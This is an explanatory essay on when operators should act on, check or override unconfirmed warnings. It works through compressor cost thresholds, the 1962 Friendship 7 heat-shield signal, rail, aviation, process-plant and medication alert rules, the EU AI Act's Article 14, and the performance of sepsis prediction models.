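Suppose each reading of the compressor costs £1,000. A faulty machine gives an abnormal reading 70% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, so an abnormal reading has a likelihood ratio of 7 and a normal one has a ratio of 1/3. The crew starts at 5.1% and sets its limits at 0.6% and 50%. Two normal readings bring the probability down to 0.6%, and the crew carries on. Two abnormal readings take it to 73%, and the crew stops the machine. One of each leaves it at 11%, so the crew keeps testing. (Wald's formulas give the same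 plan if the crew tolerates condemning 5% of sound machines and passing 11% of faulty ones. The formulas are approximate, and the plan's actual error rates are about 2% and 10%.)

The crew takes 2.7 readings on average, and the plan's expected cost, including mistakes, is about £14,200. A crew that always took three readings and then chose the cheaper action would expect to pay £20,700. The best fixed number would be six or seven readings, at about £15,900. Testing in stages saves money because most sound machines need only two readings, so the crew can put more effort into the unclear cases.

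The method fails if the readings share an error, such as a stuck sensor. It also has no time limit, so mixed results could keep the crew testing while a fault grows. The crew should therefore decide beforehand when to stop taking readings and what to do then. It must also set the limits before seeing any results, for the same reason that it should write down what a benign explanation predicts.

### Uncertain probabilities

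Operators seldom know a probability as precisely as 5.1%. For a single decision where the loss from each outcome is fixed, they should average the probabilities they consider possible, weighting each by how plausible it is. Suppose an operator can't tell whether the three warnings were independent. The probability of a fault is 92.5% if they were and 5.1% if they were partly dependent. An operator who finds the two cases equally plausible after seeing all the evidence should act as if the probability were about 49%.

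Without a check, the crew should stop if it thinks there is more than about a 6% chance that the warnings were independent. To carry on, it has to be about 94% sure that they had a common cause, so thinking this is probable is not enough.

Finding out where the warnings came from is also valuable when the crew is unsure whether they are independent. If the crew gives equal weight to both possibilities, its best choice without further investigation is to send the mechanic, at an expected cost of £97,800. If it first learned for certain whether the warnings were independent, it would stop in one case and send the mechanic in the other, and its expected cost would average £57,400. That information is therefore worth about £40,000, and tracing the three alarms to their sensors may take only a few minutes with a wiring diagram.

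Sometimes the crew has no sensible basis for weights and can give only a range for the probability, say 2% to 30%. It can then compare the worst regret from each choice, meaning the most it could lose compared with the better option. If the probability is 30%, carrying on costs £200,000 more on average than stopping. If it is 2%, stopping costs £80,000 more on average than carrying on, so stopping has the smaller worst regret. This method is cautious and depends heavily on the ends of the range, so someone who widens the range to be safe can change the answer without any new evidence.

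### Irreversible losses

Comparing options by expected cost means treating a 1% chance of losing £100 million as equivalent to losing £1 million for certain. That is reasonable for a large company that faces many similar decisions and can absorb the losses. Expected cost is a poor guide if the loss would bankrupt the plant's owner, and it leaves out most of what matters if someone could die.

One response is to value the loss more highly. If managers treated a compressor failure as equivalent to losing £20 million because it could kill someone, the threshold for a £100,000 stop would be 0.5%. The crew should then stop, because the 5.1% probability of failure is above that threshold. The mechanic's examination would not help, since a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.54%, which is still above the threshold. The crew would need a better check to justify carrying on.

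Operators can usually restart after a stop if new evidence shows that the warning was false, but they can't undo an explosion caused by carrying on. This makes stopping somewhat more valuable when better information is on its way. However, stops can also do permanent harm. Shutting off a patient's ventilator after a doubtful fault alarm may be worse than the fault, and a chemical reactor may be most dangerous during an unplanned shutdown.

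Operators cannot treat an irreversible loss as infinitely bad. If they did, any warning with a non-zero chance of being correct would require a stop, and the machine would never run. Managers have to accept some risk, and should count how often they accept it. If each decision to override a warning carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, 100 independent overrides carry a 39% chance of at least one disaster.

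### John Glenn's heat shield, 1962

On 20 February 1962, John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth, in the capsule Friendship 7. Early in his second orbit, controllers at Cape Canaveral noticed a signal that the capsule's landing bag had deployed. The bag was folded behind the heat shield and was supposed to cushion the landing by opening just before splashdown, when the shield dropped away from the capsule. If the signal was correct, the shield was already loose. Glenn would not survive re-entry without the shield, whose surface would reach about 3,000°F.

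Most of the evidence suggested a false signal. According to NASA's *Results of the First United States Manned Orbital Space Flight* (1962), Glenn had no warning in the cockpit and had reported no unusual noise or movement. Maxime Faget, the capsule's chief designer, recalled in a 1998 NOVA interview (*To the Moon; Interview with Maxime "Max" Faget*) that only one of three position sensors showed a loose shield.

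To get more evidence, the controllers asked Glenn on the third orbit to set the landing-bag switch to automatic and see whether a light came on. No light appeared, and he heard no bumping when the capsule turned. NASA's flight report described the results as further evidence of a false signal but "not conclusive", because other malfunctions were still possible. The lack of bumping may have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because the straps holding a package of braking rockets across the front of the shield might have kept even a loose shield from knocking against the capsule.

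Those straps also made a precaution possible. The capsule normally dropped the rocket package after the rockets fired. If Glenn kept the package, the straps might hold a loose shield in place until the air pressure was strong enough to do so. The package would then burn away.

Keeping the package also had risks. An engineer at the Cape telephoned Faget, who said that it should be safe as long as all three rockets had fired. According to *Mercury Mission Accomplished*, a chapter in NASA's history of the project, he warned that any unburned fuel would ignite during re-entry, so the capsule would have to drop the package if a rocket failed. The burning package could also damage an intact heat shield. Faget said in the NOVA interview that wind-tunnel tests had shown re-entry with the package attached to be safe.

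The safer choice depended on how likely the shield was to be loose and how dangerous it was to keep the package. Suppose a loose shield would certainly have killed Glenn without the straps, the straps would have saved him half the time, and keeping the package had a 0.5% chance of killing him if the shield was sound. Keeping it would then have been safer if the probability of a loose shield was above about 1%. If the package carried a 5% risk, that threshold would have been about 9%. These figures are not NASA's, but they show why the wind-tunnel tests mattered so much. The controllers had little hope of proving that the shield was secure, but the tests had already given them evidence about the danger of keeping the package.

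The chapter says that the engineers monitoring the capsule's systems wanted to drop the package, while those analysing the data wanted to keep it. The flight director, Christopher Kraft, and his superior, Walter Williams, decided that keeping it was safer. Kraft gave a different account in his 2001 autobiography. He wrote that he had been convinced the signal was false, that the possibility of leftover fuel alarmed him, and that his superiors overruled him.

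Because the rockets fired before the capsule reached the atmosphere, the controllers could check whether Faget's condition held while they could still drop the package. At first they told Glenn to keep it only until he was over Texas. The rockets fired as planned, and the Texas station told him to keep the package into re-entry.

The action still had drawbacks. Glenn had to retract the periscope and start part of the re-entry sequence by hand. Burning pieces of the package flew past his window, and he feared they were pieces of the heat shield. Nobody had told him plainly about the signal, but he had worked out from the controllers' questions what worried them.

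The shield had been secure all along. Inspectors later found a loose stem on the switch meant to detect its release, and believed this had caused the signal. The package had little effect on the heat the shield absorbed, but the flight did not show whether the straps would have held a loose shield.

Mission Control accepted one risk to avoid another, although the National Archives' *Astronaut John Glenn and the Friendship 7 Mission* says it "took no chances". The decision looks sound because the controllers had a specific reason to think the remedy would help, test results on its danger, and a condition for abandoning it. They would have had less justification for acting on a doubtful signal if the remedy had been untested.

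### The evidence each choice requires

In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Kraft described how his team prepared for such decisions. They asked the engineers which measurements would show that each spacecraft system was failing, and whether heat, cold or pressure around an instrument could distort its reading. They also asked how long each system could keep working outside its normal limits, which determines how much time there is to check.

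Without a direct measurement, operators can respond to the wrong cause. On an early orbital flight, small thrusters leaked, and experts blamed freezing. The team put a temperature sensor on the next spacecraft and found that the parts were overheating. Adding a heater to prevent freezing would have made the leak worse.

The table lists what an operator should know before making each choice. The figures in the last column are for a compressor that costs £100,000 to stop and £1 million if it fails, with a £5,000 check that finds 90% of faults. Except in the last row, they assume a fault cannot cause a failure during the check.

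| Choice | Evidence about the fault | Evidence about the action | Probability of a fault for the compressor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override the warning and carry on | The sensors work and would probably have shown this fault. Repeated warnings with a common cause count once. Any benign explanation has survived a test that could have refuted it. | The remaining risk costs less than a stop, and no available check is worth its price. | Below 0.6%, or below 10% if no check is possible |
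| Comply and stop | The probability is above the threshold, even if the warning is more likely false than true. | Stopping would prevent most of the loss and is not itself more dangerous than the fault. | Above 50%, or above 10% if no check is possible |
| Check first | The fault is unlikely to cause serious harm before the result arrives. | At least one possible result would change the decision. The check can reveal faults that the earlier sensors missed. | Between 0.6% and 50% |
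| Take a limited protective action while checking | The fault could cause serious harm before the check ends. | The action would reduce that harm, costs little if the warning is false, and has a set end point. Someone has tested or estimated its own risks. | Between 1.1% and 34%, if reduced load costs £3,000 and cuts the chance of failure during the check from 50% to 10% |

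## Written rules for a warning that inspection does not confirm

A crew facing an unconfirmed warning rarely has time to work out thresholds and may be under pressure to keep running, so many industries decide in advance how to respond. A workable rule specifies the default action, the evidence that permits an override, who may decide, and when the permission ends. If any of these is missing, people tend to choose whatever keeps the machine running, as Enbridge's staff did when they restarted the clock on their ten-minute rule.

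### Trains with hazardous cargo

Circular OT-55, a set of recommended practices from the American freight railroads' trade association, includes a rule for warnings that inspection does not confirm. The rule applies to "key trains", which carry the most dangerous cargo. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Wayside Detector System Study* (2026) describes the version in effect since July 2022. If a trackside detector reports a defective bearing on a key train and a visual inspection finds no sign of a defect, the train may not exceed 30 mph until it has passed the next detector or reached a terminal for a mechanical inspection. If the same car sets off the next detector, or someone finds it defective, the crew must remove it from the train.

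A train now counts as a key train if it carries one tank car of a substance that is poisonous to inhale, or 20 loads of any mix of hazardous materials. An earlier edition of the circular, *Recommended Railroad Operating Practices For Transportation of Hazardous Materials* (2005), by the Association of American Railroads, set the threshold for poisonous cargo at five tank cars.

The rule combines a limited protective action with a further check. Key trains may normally run at up to 50 mph, and slowing from 50 mph to 30 mph cuts the energy of a derailment by 64%. Over 15 miles, the lower speed adds 12 minutes to the journey, which is a small delay for the railroad but also allows more time for a failing bearing to give out.

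The next detector is a separate instrument, so a calibration error in the first one cannot cause a second alarm. Suppose a bearing has a 20% chance of being defective after the inspection, and the next detector would flag 60% of defective bearings but only 1% of sound ones. A second alarm raises the probability of a defect to 94%, which justifies removing the car without further debate. If there is no alarm, the probability falls only to 9%, yet the speed limit ends. That may be too early, since the leaking bearing at Warner Robins passed several detectors without an alert before it failed. A train can also derail before it reaches the next detector, as at Sandusky, where the locomotive left the rails within two miles.

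Under another provision, a train with overheated wheels on single track may continue at 30 mph only as far as the next siding, yard or stretch of multiple track, where the crew must inspect it. The permission therefore ends at a known place even if no detector lies ahead.

Some cross-checking happens before anyone stops a train. Under one industry classification, a bearing counts as defective if it is at least 170°F hotter than the outside air, or at least 95°F hotter than the bearing at the other end of its axle. In either case, someone must also confirm that it is hotter than the next-hottest bearing on the same side. These comparisons help rule out shared causes such as hot weather.

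The speed limit in OT-55 is mandatory, but the rule depends on an inspection whose quality can vary widely. In its 2024 advisory, the Federal Railroad Administration recommended that anyone who might evaluate a suspect bearing be trained and experienced in doing so, and that such people be available at all hours. It also recommended back-up staff for the desks that monitor detectors, so that no desk is empty during a break.

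The FRA's 2024 advisory recommended extending the key-train procedure to trains carrying any quantity of hazardous materials. *FRA makes safety recommendations for hotbox detector warnings*, an article in *Trains*, reported the agency's view that letting any such train continue without restrictions after a hot-bearing alert was "likely not appropriate". The advisory also noted that the rate of bearing accidents had stayed roughly constant although railroads reported using more detectors. This is weak evidence about the detectors themselves, because other causes of accidents may have changed, but it fits the agency's view that railroads need to respond better to the data they already have.

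None of this is binding federal law. The advisory is guidance, and federal rules do not require railroads to use hot-bearing detectors or specify when a reading should stop a train, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *The Railway Safety Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would mandate detectors. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that a House committee added a version to a larger transport bill in May by 54 votes to 11. That version, offered by Nehls (2026) as the *Railway Safety Act of 2026*, would also bar railroads from limiting the time an employee needs to complete an inspection. The measure had not become law by 21 November, when *Rail safety legislation within reach for Senate Democrats* (Datoc and Sivak, 2026) reported that Senator Maria Cantwell considered it a priority for the Commerce Committee. The federal advisory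 committee working on detector practices had paused its work, according to the Minnesota study.

### Terrain and collision warnings

Pilots have only seconds to respond to a terrain warning, so aviation rules put action before diagnosis. European operating rules require the captain to correct the flight path immediately when a ground-proximity system detects that the aircraft is too close to the ground. Under Airbus's procedure for terrain alerts, the crew must pull up at night or in cloud without stopping to diagnose the alert. The one exception is in daylight and clear weather, with the terrain and obstacles plainly in sight, when the crew may treat the alert as a caution and correct the path until the alert stops or the aircraft is safe.

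This exception requires a check with very high coverage, since a pilot who can see the ground ahead would almost certainly see a mountain. The captain's explanation at Mount Salak does not qualify, because he suspected a database error, which is not the same as seeing the ground ahead, and there was cloud around the ridge.

The costs also justify a strict default. If a needless climb costs £5,000 and a crash costs £500 million, climbing is worthwhile whenever the chance of hitting the ground exceeds one in 100,000. Pilots could rarely establish in the time available that the chance was that low by reasoning about the reliability of a database.

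Collision-avoidance equipment leaves pilots even less discretion. When two suitably equipped aircraft are on course to collide, their systems exchange data and choose compatible manoeuvres, typically a climb for one and a descent for the other. Each crew's instruction, called a resolution advisory, works best if both crews obey and can become dangerous if one does the opposite.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was covering two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed the system, so both aircraft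 descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories began, killing all 71 people on board.

The controller repeated his instruction because he did not know about the advisories. Maintenance work had also disabled the visual display of his own conflict alert. German investigators criticised the decisions made that night, but also found that the international and company rules on collision-avoidance equipment were incomplete and partly contradictory. The rules could have been fixed earlier, because two Japan Airlines aircraft had narrowly missed each other in January 2001 after a similar conflict between a controller's instruction and an advisory.

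The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, tightened its procedures in 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if a controller's instruction contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall or of nearby ground, for example, take priority. Pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict.

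Seeing another aircraft does not permit a pilot to override the warning. The pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and relative height is hard to judge, especially at night. Unlike a mountain, the other aircraft also moves, and its crew is responding to its own instruction. Even if a pilot correctly judges that a controller is more reliable than the equipment, the pilot cannot know which one the other crew is following. A fixed priority lets each crew predict the other's response, which they could not do if each relied on its own judgement.

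### Voting between channels

Refineries and nuclear plants often resolve disagreements between sensors without involving an operator. In two-out-of-three voting, three separate channels measure the same quantity, and the safety system shuts down the process if at least two show danger.

Suppose each channel has the same error rates as the compressor's assessor, which warns of 90% of faults and gives a false alarm in 5% of fault-free cases. If the channels err independently and 1% of cases involve a fault, the choice of voting rule has these effects:

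| Channels needed for a shutdown | Faults missed | False shutdowns, as a share of fault-free cases | Probability of a fault, given a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 10% | 5% | 15.4% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 57.5% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% | 98.3% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both false alarms and missed faults compared with a single channel, whereas moving a threshold cannot reduce both. If one channel warns and the other two do not, the probability of a fault is 0.2%, lower than before any channel reported. The process can keep running while a technician finds out why one channel differs from the others.

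An error shared by all three channels weakens the scheme. If some common cause made them all warn in 1% of fault-free cases, false shutdowns would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%. Designers therefore separate the channels' power supplies and cables, and sometimes use different types of instrument.

Voting also works only if every channel could detect the fault in question. Two thermometers can reasonably outvote a third that reads too high, but not an assessor that has detected a crack from vibration, because a cracked bearing may still be cool. A plant that counts every normal gauge reading as a vote against the assessor may be counting gauges that cannot detect the fault.

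The rules must also cover a channel that is out of service. If the plant ignores the channel, both remaining channels have to agree, and the system misses 19% of faults in this example. If technicians instead set the broken channel to read "danger", either of the others can trigger a shutdown. Missed faults fall to 1%, but false shutdowns rise to 9.75%. For many reactor protection channels, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications give staff a set number of hours to put a failed channel into the "danger" state. Otherwise, they must shut the reactor down. They may bypass a channel for testing, but only for a limited time.

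### Temporary alarm suppression

Operators sometimes need to silence an alarm that keeps repeating because of a known defect. Two process-industry standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, allow this under controls. An operator can "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited period before it automatically returns. The operator can also view a list of all shelved alarms, so a new shift knows which warnings it will not receive.

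The standards treat other kinds of suppression separately. Designers can program the system to hide an alarm when it has no meaning, such as a low-flow alarm on a switched-off pump. If technicians take an alarm out of service for repair, the plant needs an authorisation procedure and may need a substitute, such as someone reading a local gauge every hour.

Shelving needs a time limit because a shelved alarm cannot alert operators to a new fault. Staff can get around the limit by shelving the same alarm at the start of each shift. Three eight-hour shelvings a day keep the alarm off continuously, though each one looks temporary in the log. A plant could prevent this by letting an operator shelve an alarm once and requiring an engineer's approval and a repair date for any renewal.

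### Recorded reasons in medicine

Clinicians have much more freedom than pilots to override a warning. Many prescribing systems let a doctor override a drug alert by choosing a reason from a list or typing one, such as "patient has tolerated this before". The system records the reason, but the record protects the patient only if somebody checks whether the reason was sound.

Nanji and colleagues carried out such a check in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Prescribers had overridden 52.6% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate, but this share varied greatly by alert type.

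| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Judging by the audit, these two alerts need different remedies, which a hospital would miss if it looked only at override rates. The allergy alerts mostly need better allergy records or narrower triggers, because doctors are usually right to dismiss them. The kidney alerts need a stronger default, such as a suggested lower dose or a pharmacist's review before the order goes through.

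In a 2018 study of intensive care units, Wong and colleagues judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. They found actual or potential drug injuries about six times as often after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. However, reviewers who know about an injury may judge the override more harshly, which would exaggerate the difference.

Recorded reasons for dismissing a warning also need to expire when the facts behind them change. A doctor may correctly dismiss a kidney alert in March, but the same reason could be wrong in June if a new blood test shows that the patient's kidneys have deteriorated. The system could silence the alert until the results change, then show it again with the new result.

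### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it in any particular situation. Overseers must also be able to stop the system safely. The Act classifies systems as high-risk based on what they are for, not on how likely a particular machine is to fail.

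These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in critical infrastructure. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. For systems built into regulated products, the duties start in 2028.

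An assessor that acts as a safety component in a gas supply network could fall under the 2027 date, but one built into factory machinery may not fall directly under the Act. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the amendment removes products covered by the EU's Machinery Regulation from the Act's direct application and lets the European Commission add AI requirements under that regulation instead.

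Article 14 ensures that operators can override the system but does not specify what evidence would justify doing so. It allows an operator to dismiss a correct warning on a hunch as well as after comparing five instruments. The article also names over-reliance but not the opposite error of ignoring the system, which a crew tired of false alarms is more likely to make. Making operators aware of automation bias may not help much by itself, since the students whom Skitka taught about it still followed many wrong directives. A plant that complies with Article 14 would still need its own rule for each warning.

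| Rule | Default action | Evidence that permits an exception | Who decides | When the exception ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OT-55, bearing alarm | Inspect the train | A visual inspection finds no defect, which permits travel at up to 30 mph | Train crew and operations centre | At the next detector or a terminal |
| Terrain alert | Pull up at once | Daylight, clear weather and terrain plainly in sight | Pilots | When the pilots lose sight of the terrain |
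| Resolution advisory | Follow it, whatever the controller says | Following it would endanger the aircraft | Pilots | When the aircraft is clear of the conflict |
| Two-out-of-three voting | Automatic shutdown if two channels agree | A channel needs testing or repair | Authorised plant staff | After a set number of hours |
| Alarm shelving | Respond to the alarm | A known defect or nuisance | Operator | When the timer runs out |
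| Drug alert | Reconsider the order | A reason that the prescriber records | Prescriber | Often no set limit |
| AI Act, Article 14 | None | None specified | The person assigned to oversee the system | None specified |

### Keeping the rules up to date

Any such rule depends on an estimate of how often the warning is true, and that estimate goes out of date as machines age, crews improve their maintenance or engineers change the software. To revise the estimate, a plant needs to log every warning along with the assessor's score, the other readings, the decision, who made it and why, and what the machine's condition turned out to be. Railroad crews already record much of this. According to the Minnesota Department of Transportation, their reports typically include the alert, the inspection findings, the action taken and any speed restriction.

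The machine's true condition is the hardest log entry to fill in. Suppose a crew gets 100 warnings, of which 16 are true. It strips the machine down after 50 warnings and finds eight faults. It overrides the other 50. Eight of those are also true, but only two of the eight faults cause a breakdown before the log closes. The log therefore shows 10 true warnings, for a predictive value of 10% instead of 16%, which gives the crew a false reason to override more often. Stripping down a random sample of the overridden machines would correct the bias, though a small sample would give only a rough figure.

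Managers should be slow to retire an alarm because of a run of false warnings. When the £5,000 mechanic's check is available, a compressor warning is worth investigating if it has more than about a 0.6% chance of being true. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is lower than that would take nearly 500 logged warnings in a row without a real fault. If no check were possible and the threshold for stopping were 10%, 29 such warnings would be enough. The result applies only while the machine and the assessor stay the same.

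Repairing an alarm usually takes less evidence. For example, fixing the duplicate tracks in the West African airspace would have removed most of the conflict alerts without making real conflicts harder to detect. The process-industry standards encourage plants to find such cases by ranking alarms by frequency, because a few faulty alarms often produce much of the load. After a repair, engineers should test the new settings on data from past faults to make sure the assessor still warns of them.

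An alarm is a good candidate for removal if no operator could do anything useful in response. ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a message that requires none belongs in a log or a maintenance report. Engineers can identify these messages by asking what the operator should do about each one, without waiting for hundreds of warnings.

The log should also record breaches of the rule. If crews exceed a time limit in most cases, either the limit is wrong or the plant is tolerating a dangerous habit. Managers need to determine which before there is an accident.

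### Rigid rules or discretion

Letting operators override warnings is valuable if they can tell true warnings from false ones, which can be checked in the log. For the compressor with no mechanic available, where a failure costs £1 million, a rule to stop after every warning costs £100,000 each time. If operators may use their judgement and correctly override 60% of the false warnings, that saves about £51,000 per warning, but they will also override some true ones. Discretion is cheaper overall as long as they wrongly override fewer than 37% of the true warnings.

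If a failure would cost £20 million, that limit falls to 1.7%, because mistakes by equally skilled operators would then cost far more than their good decisions save.

The record needed to justify discretion grows in the same way. A log of 100 compressor warnings would contain about 15 true ones. If operators had overridden none of those, their real rate of wrong overrides could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. That rate is low enough to justify discretion for the £1 million failure but far too high for the £20 million one. The larger failure would require a record of about 1,200 warnings with no wrong overrides, and crews rarely have that much experience of real faults.

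No one writing a rigid rule can foresee every case. A train crew that obeyed a fixed order to stop might halt on a burning bridge. Operators are also more likely to evade burdensome rules, particularly if most of the warnings are false, as happened with the ten-minute rule at Enbridge. Crews are more likely to obey OT-55, because slowing down delays a train by a few minutes, whereas abandoning a car at every unconfirmed alarm would delay it by hours.

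Plants can also let anyone at the scene choose a more cautious action than the rule requires, but demand named evidence and the approval of someone not responsible for keeping to the schedule before anyone takes a less cautious one. At Sandusky, this rule would have required the chief dispatcher to have evidence that the locomotive was safe to move before overruling the people at the scene. The arrangement suits cases where stopping is safe. Where stopping can kill, as with a ventilator, the rule has to name the safer action for each state of the patient or machine, because "more cautious" has no single meaning.

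## Warnings from machine-learning models

Engineers set an ordinary alarm by choosing a limit for a measurement. A machine-learning model derives its own rule from past records, so its hit rate and false alarm rate depend on how closely current machines or patients resemble the ones in those records. Its score may look like a probability without being one. A language model can also produce a fluent argument for its warning. The operator can use likelihood ratios as for the compressor, but has less reason to assume that the published error rates still hold.

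### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Most of the field evidence comes from models that predict sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment saves lives, but early signs such as fever and a fast heart rate are also common in other conditions. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

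*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Its hit rate was 33% and its false alarm rate was 17%, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 6.6% to 12%, a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Clinicians were already treating most of the patients it caught, and only 183 of the stays with alerts, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

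Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The second version did better than the first at every site, and roughly doubled the share of alerts that were true. To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The likelihood ratios below follow from their figures.

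| Health system | Score needed for an alert | Patients with sepsis | Likelihood ratio of an alert | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 3.5 | 13% |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 5 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 3.5% | 10 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 1.8% | 15 | 20% |

A score of 30 would set off an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two. An alert at MetroHealth was three times as strong evidence of sepsis as one in Oregon, but a smaller share of MetroHealth's alerts were true because sepsis was much rarer there. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore be badly wrong. The score is not a probability either. In a test at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

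The 60% hit rate also leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because the model cannot score them reliably. They made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. In Michigan, where the share was highest, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases before they began.

### When the patients change

Error rates can shift without any change to the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the first Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. Total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had a third fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained.

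The rise in warnings does not prove that the model had got worse, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left sicker patients, and the study did not measure accuracy. A sudden rise in warnings can mean that there are more faults or that the model is being used on cases unlike those it was trained on. Someone has to check a sample of the new warnings to find out which.

One remedy is to let the model abstain. COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, marks patients unlike those in its training records as indeterminate. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* reports that in another hospital's intensive care unit, COMPOSER gave about 85% fewer false alarms than a plain neural network. But 24.3% of its alarms were true, compared with 23.0% for the plain network, so each alarm was hardly more credible even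 though staff had far fewer of them.

### Counting and muting the alerts

A model's rate of false alerts depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model silently on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each stay once, and 24 when they took each prediction separately and looked for sepsis in the next eight hours. The first figure is suited to deciding whom to put on a watch list, and the second to deciding whom to treat now.

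Wong and colleagues recommend muting repeated alerts, and estimate that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce their number. But Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model worse at predicting sepsis. It ranked a patient who was about to develop sepsis above one who was not 53% of the time, down from 62% without muting. Guessing would score 50%. They think that early false alerts blocked later ones that would have been correct. Some of the drop may come from the scoring method, if muted hours after a correct alert counted as misses. A mute that ends when test results change, like the one suggested for kidney alerts, would be safer.

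### What counts as a real case

A crew can take a compressor apart to check whether a warning was true, but there is no equivalent check for sepsis, so researchers have to choose a definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits. Depending on the definition, between 1.2% and 2.9% of patients had sepsis, and the model's ranking accuracy ranged from 85% to 94%. Under one definition, ranking accuracy was 90% in the emergency department but 76% in intensive care, where nearly every patient looks ill.

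The definition of sepsis in Wong and colleagues' study requires clinicians to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody treated therefore counts as a false alarm, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can raise its own chance of being counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge this problem and found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new model went live. This suggests that any such effect was small, though all four systems had already been using alerts from the older version.

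### Do the alerts help patients?

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) identifies only nine studies that tested AI decision-support systems in live care against a comparison group, four of them on sepsis. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients, those whose doctors and pharmacists got the alert received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the other patients. Four of the nine studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, describes one sepsis trial with lower mortality and another with no material effect.

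The best-known rival to Epic's model is Bayesian Health's TREWS, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2026. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that this type of clearance requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but does not require proof that it reduces deaths. In a 2022 study that Healthcare Dive describes, patients with sepsis were 18% less likely to die if a clinician had confirmed their alert within three hours. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have confirmed the clearest cases first or had more time for their patients on quieter shifts. A hospital executive's claim in MedCity News (2026) that mortality fell 3.6 points "when providers engage" has the same weakness.

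*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) found that many trainee doctors considered existing sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful. The San Diego team had more success after it gave COMPOSER access to clinical notes. When a patient's score falls near the threshold, a language model now extracts symptoms from the notes, and a separate calculation uses them to rank the possible diagnoses. The alarm then sounds only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

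Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, added a language model that reads patients' notes to an existing sepsis prediction model and tested the combination on 754 emergency visits. The share of alarms that were true rose from 25% to 58%, while the hit rate stayed at 71%. However, 18% of these patients had sepsis, and in a hospital where only 3% did, the same error rates would make only about 16% of alarms true. In earlier data, the language model had a hit rate of just 34% when it worked from the notes alone, much worse than the combination, so it was useful mainly as a second detector with different inputs.

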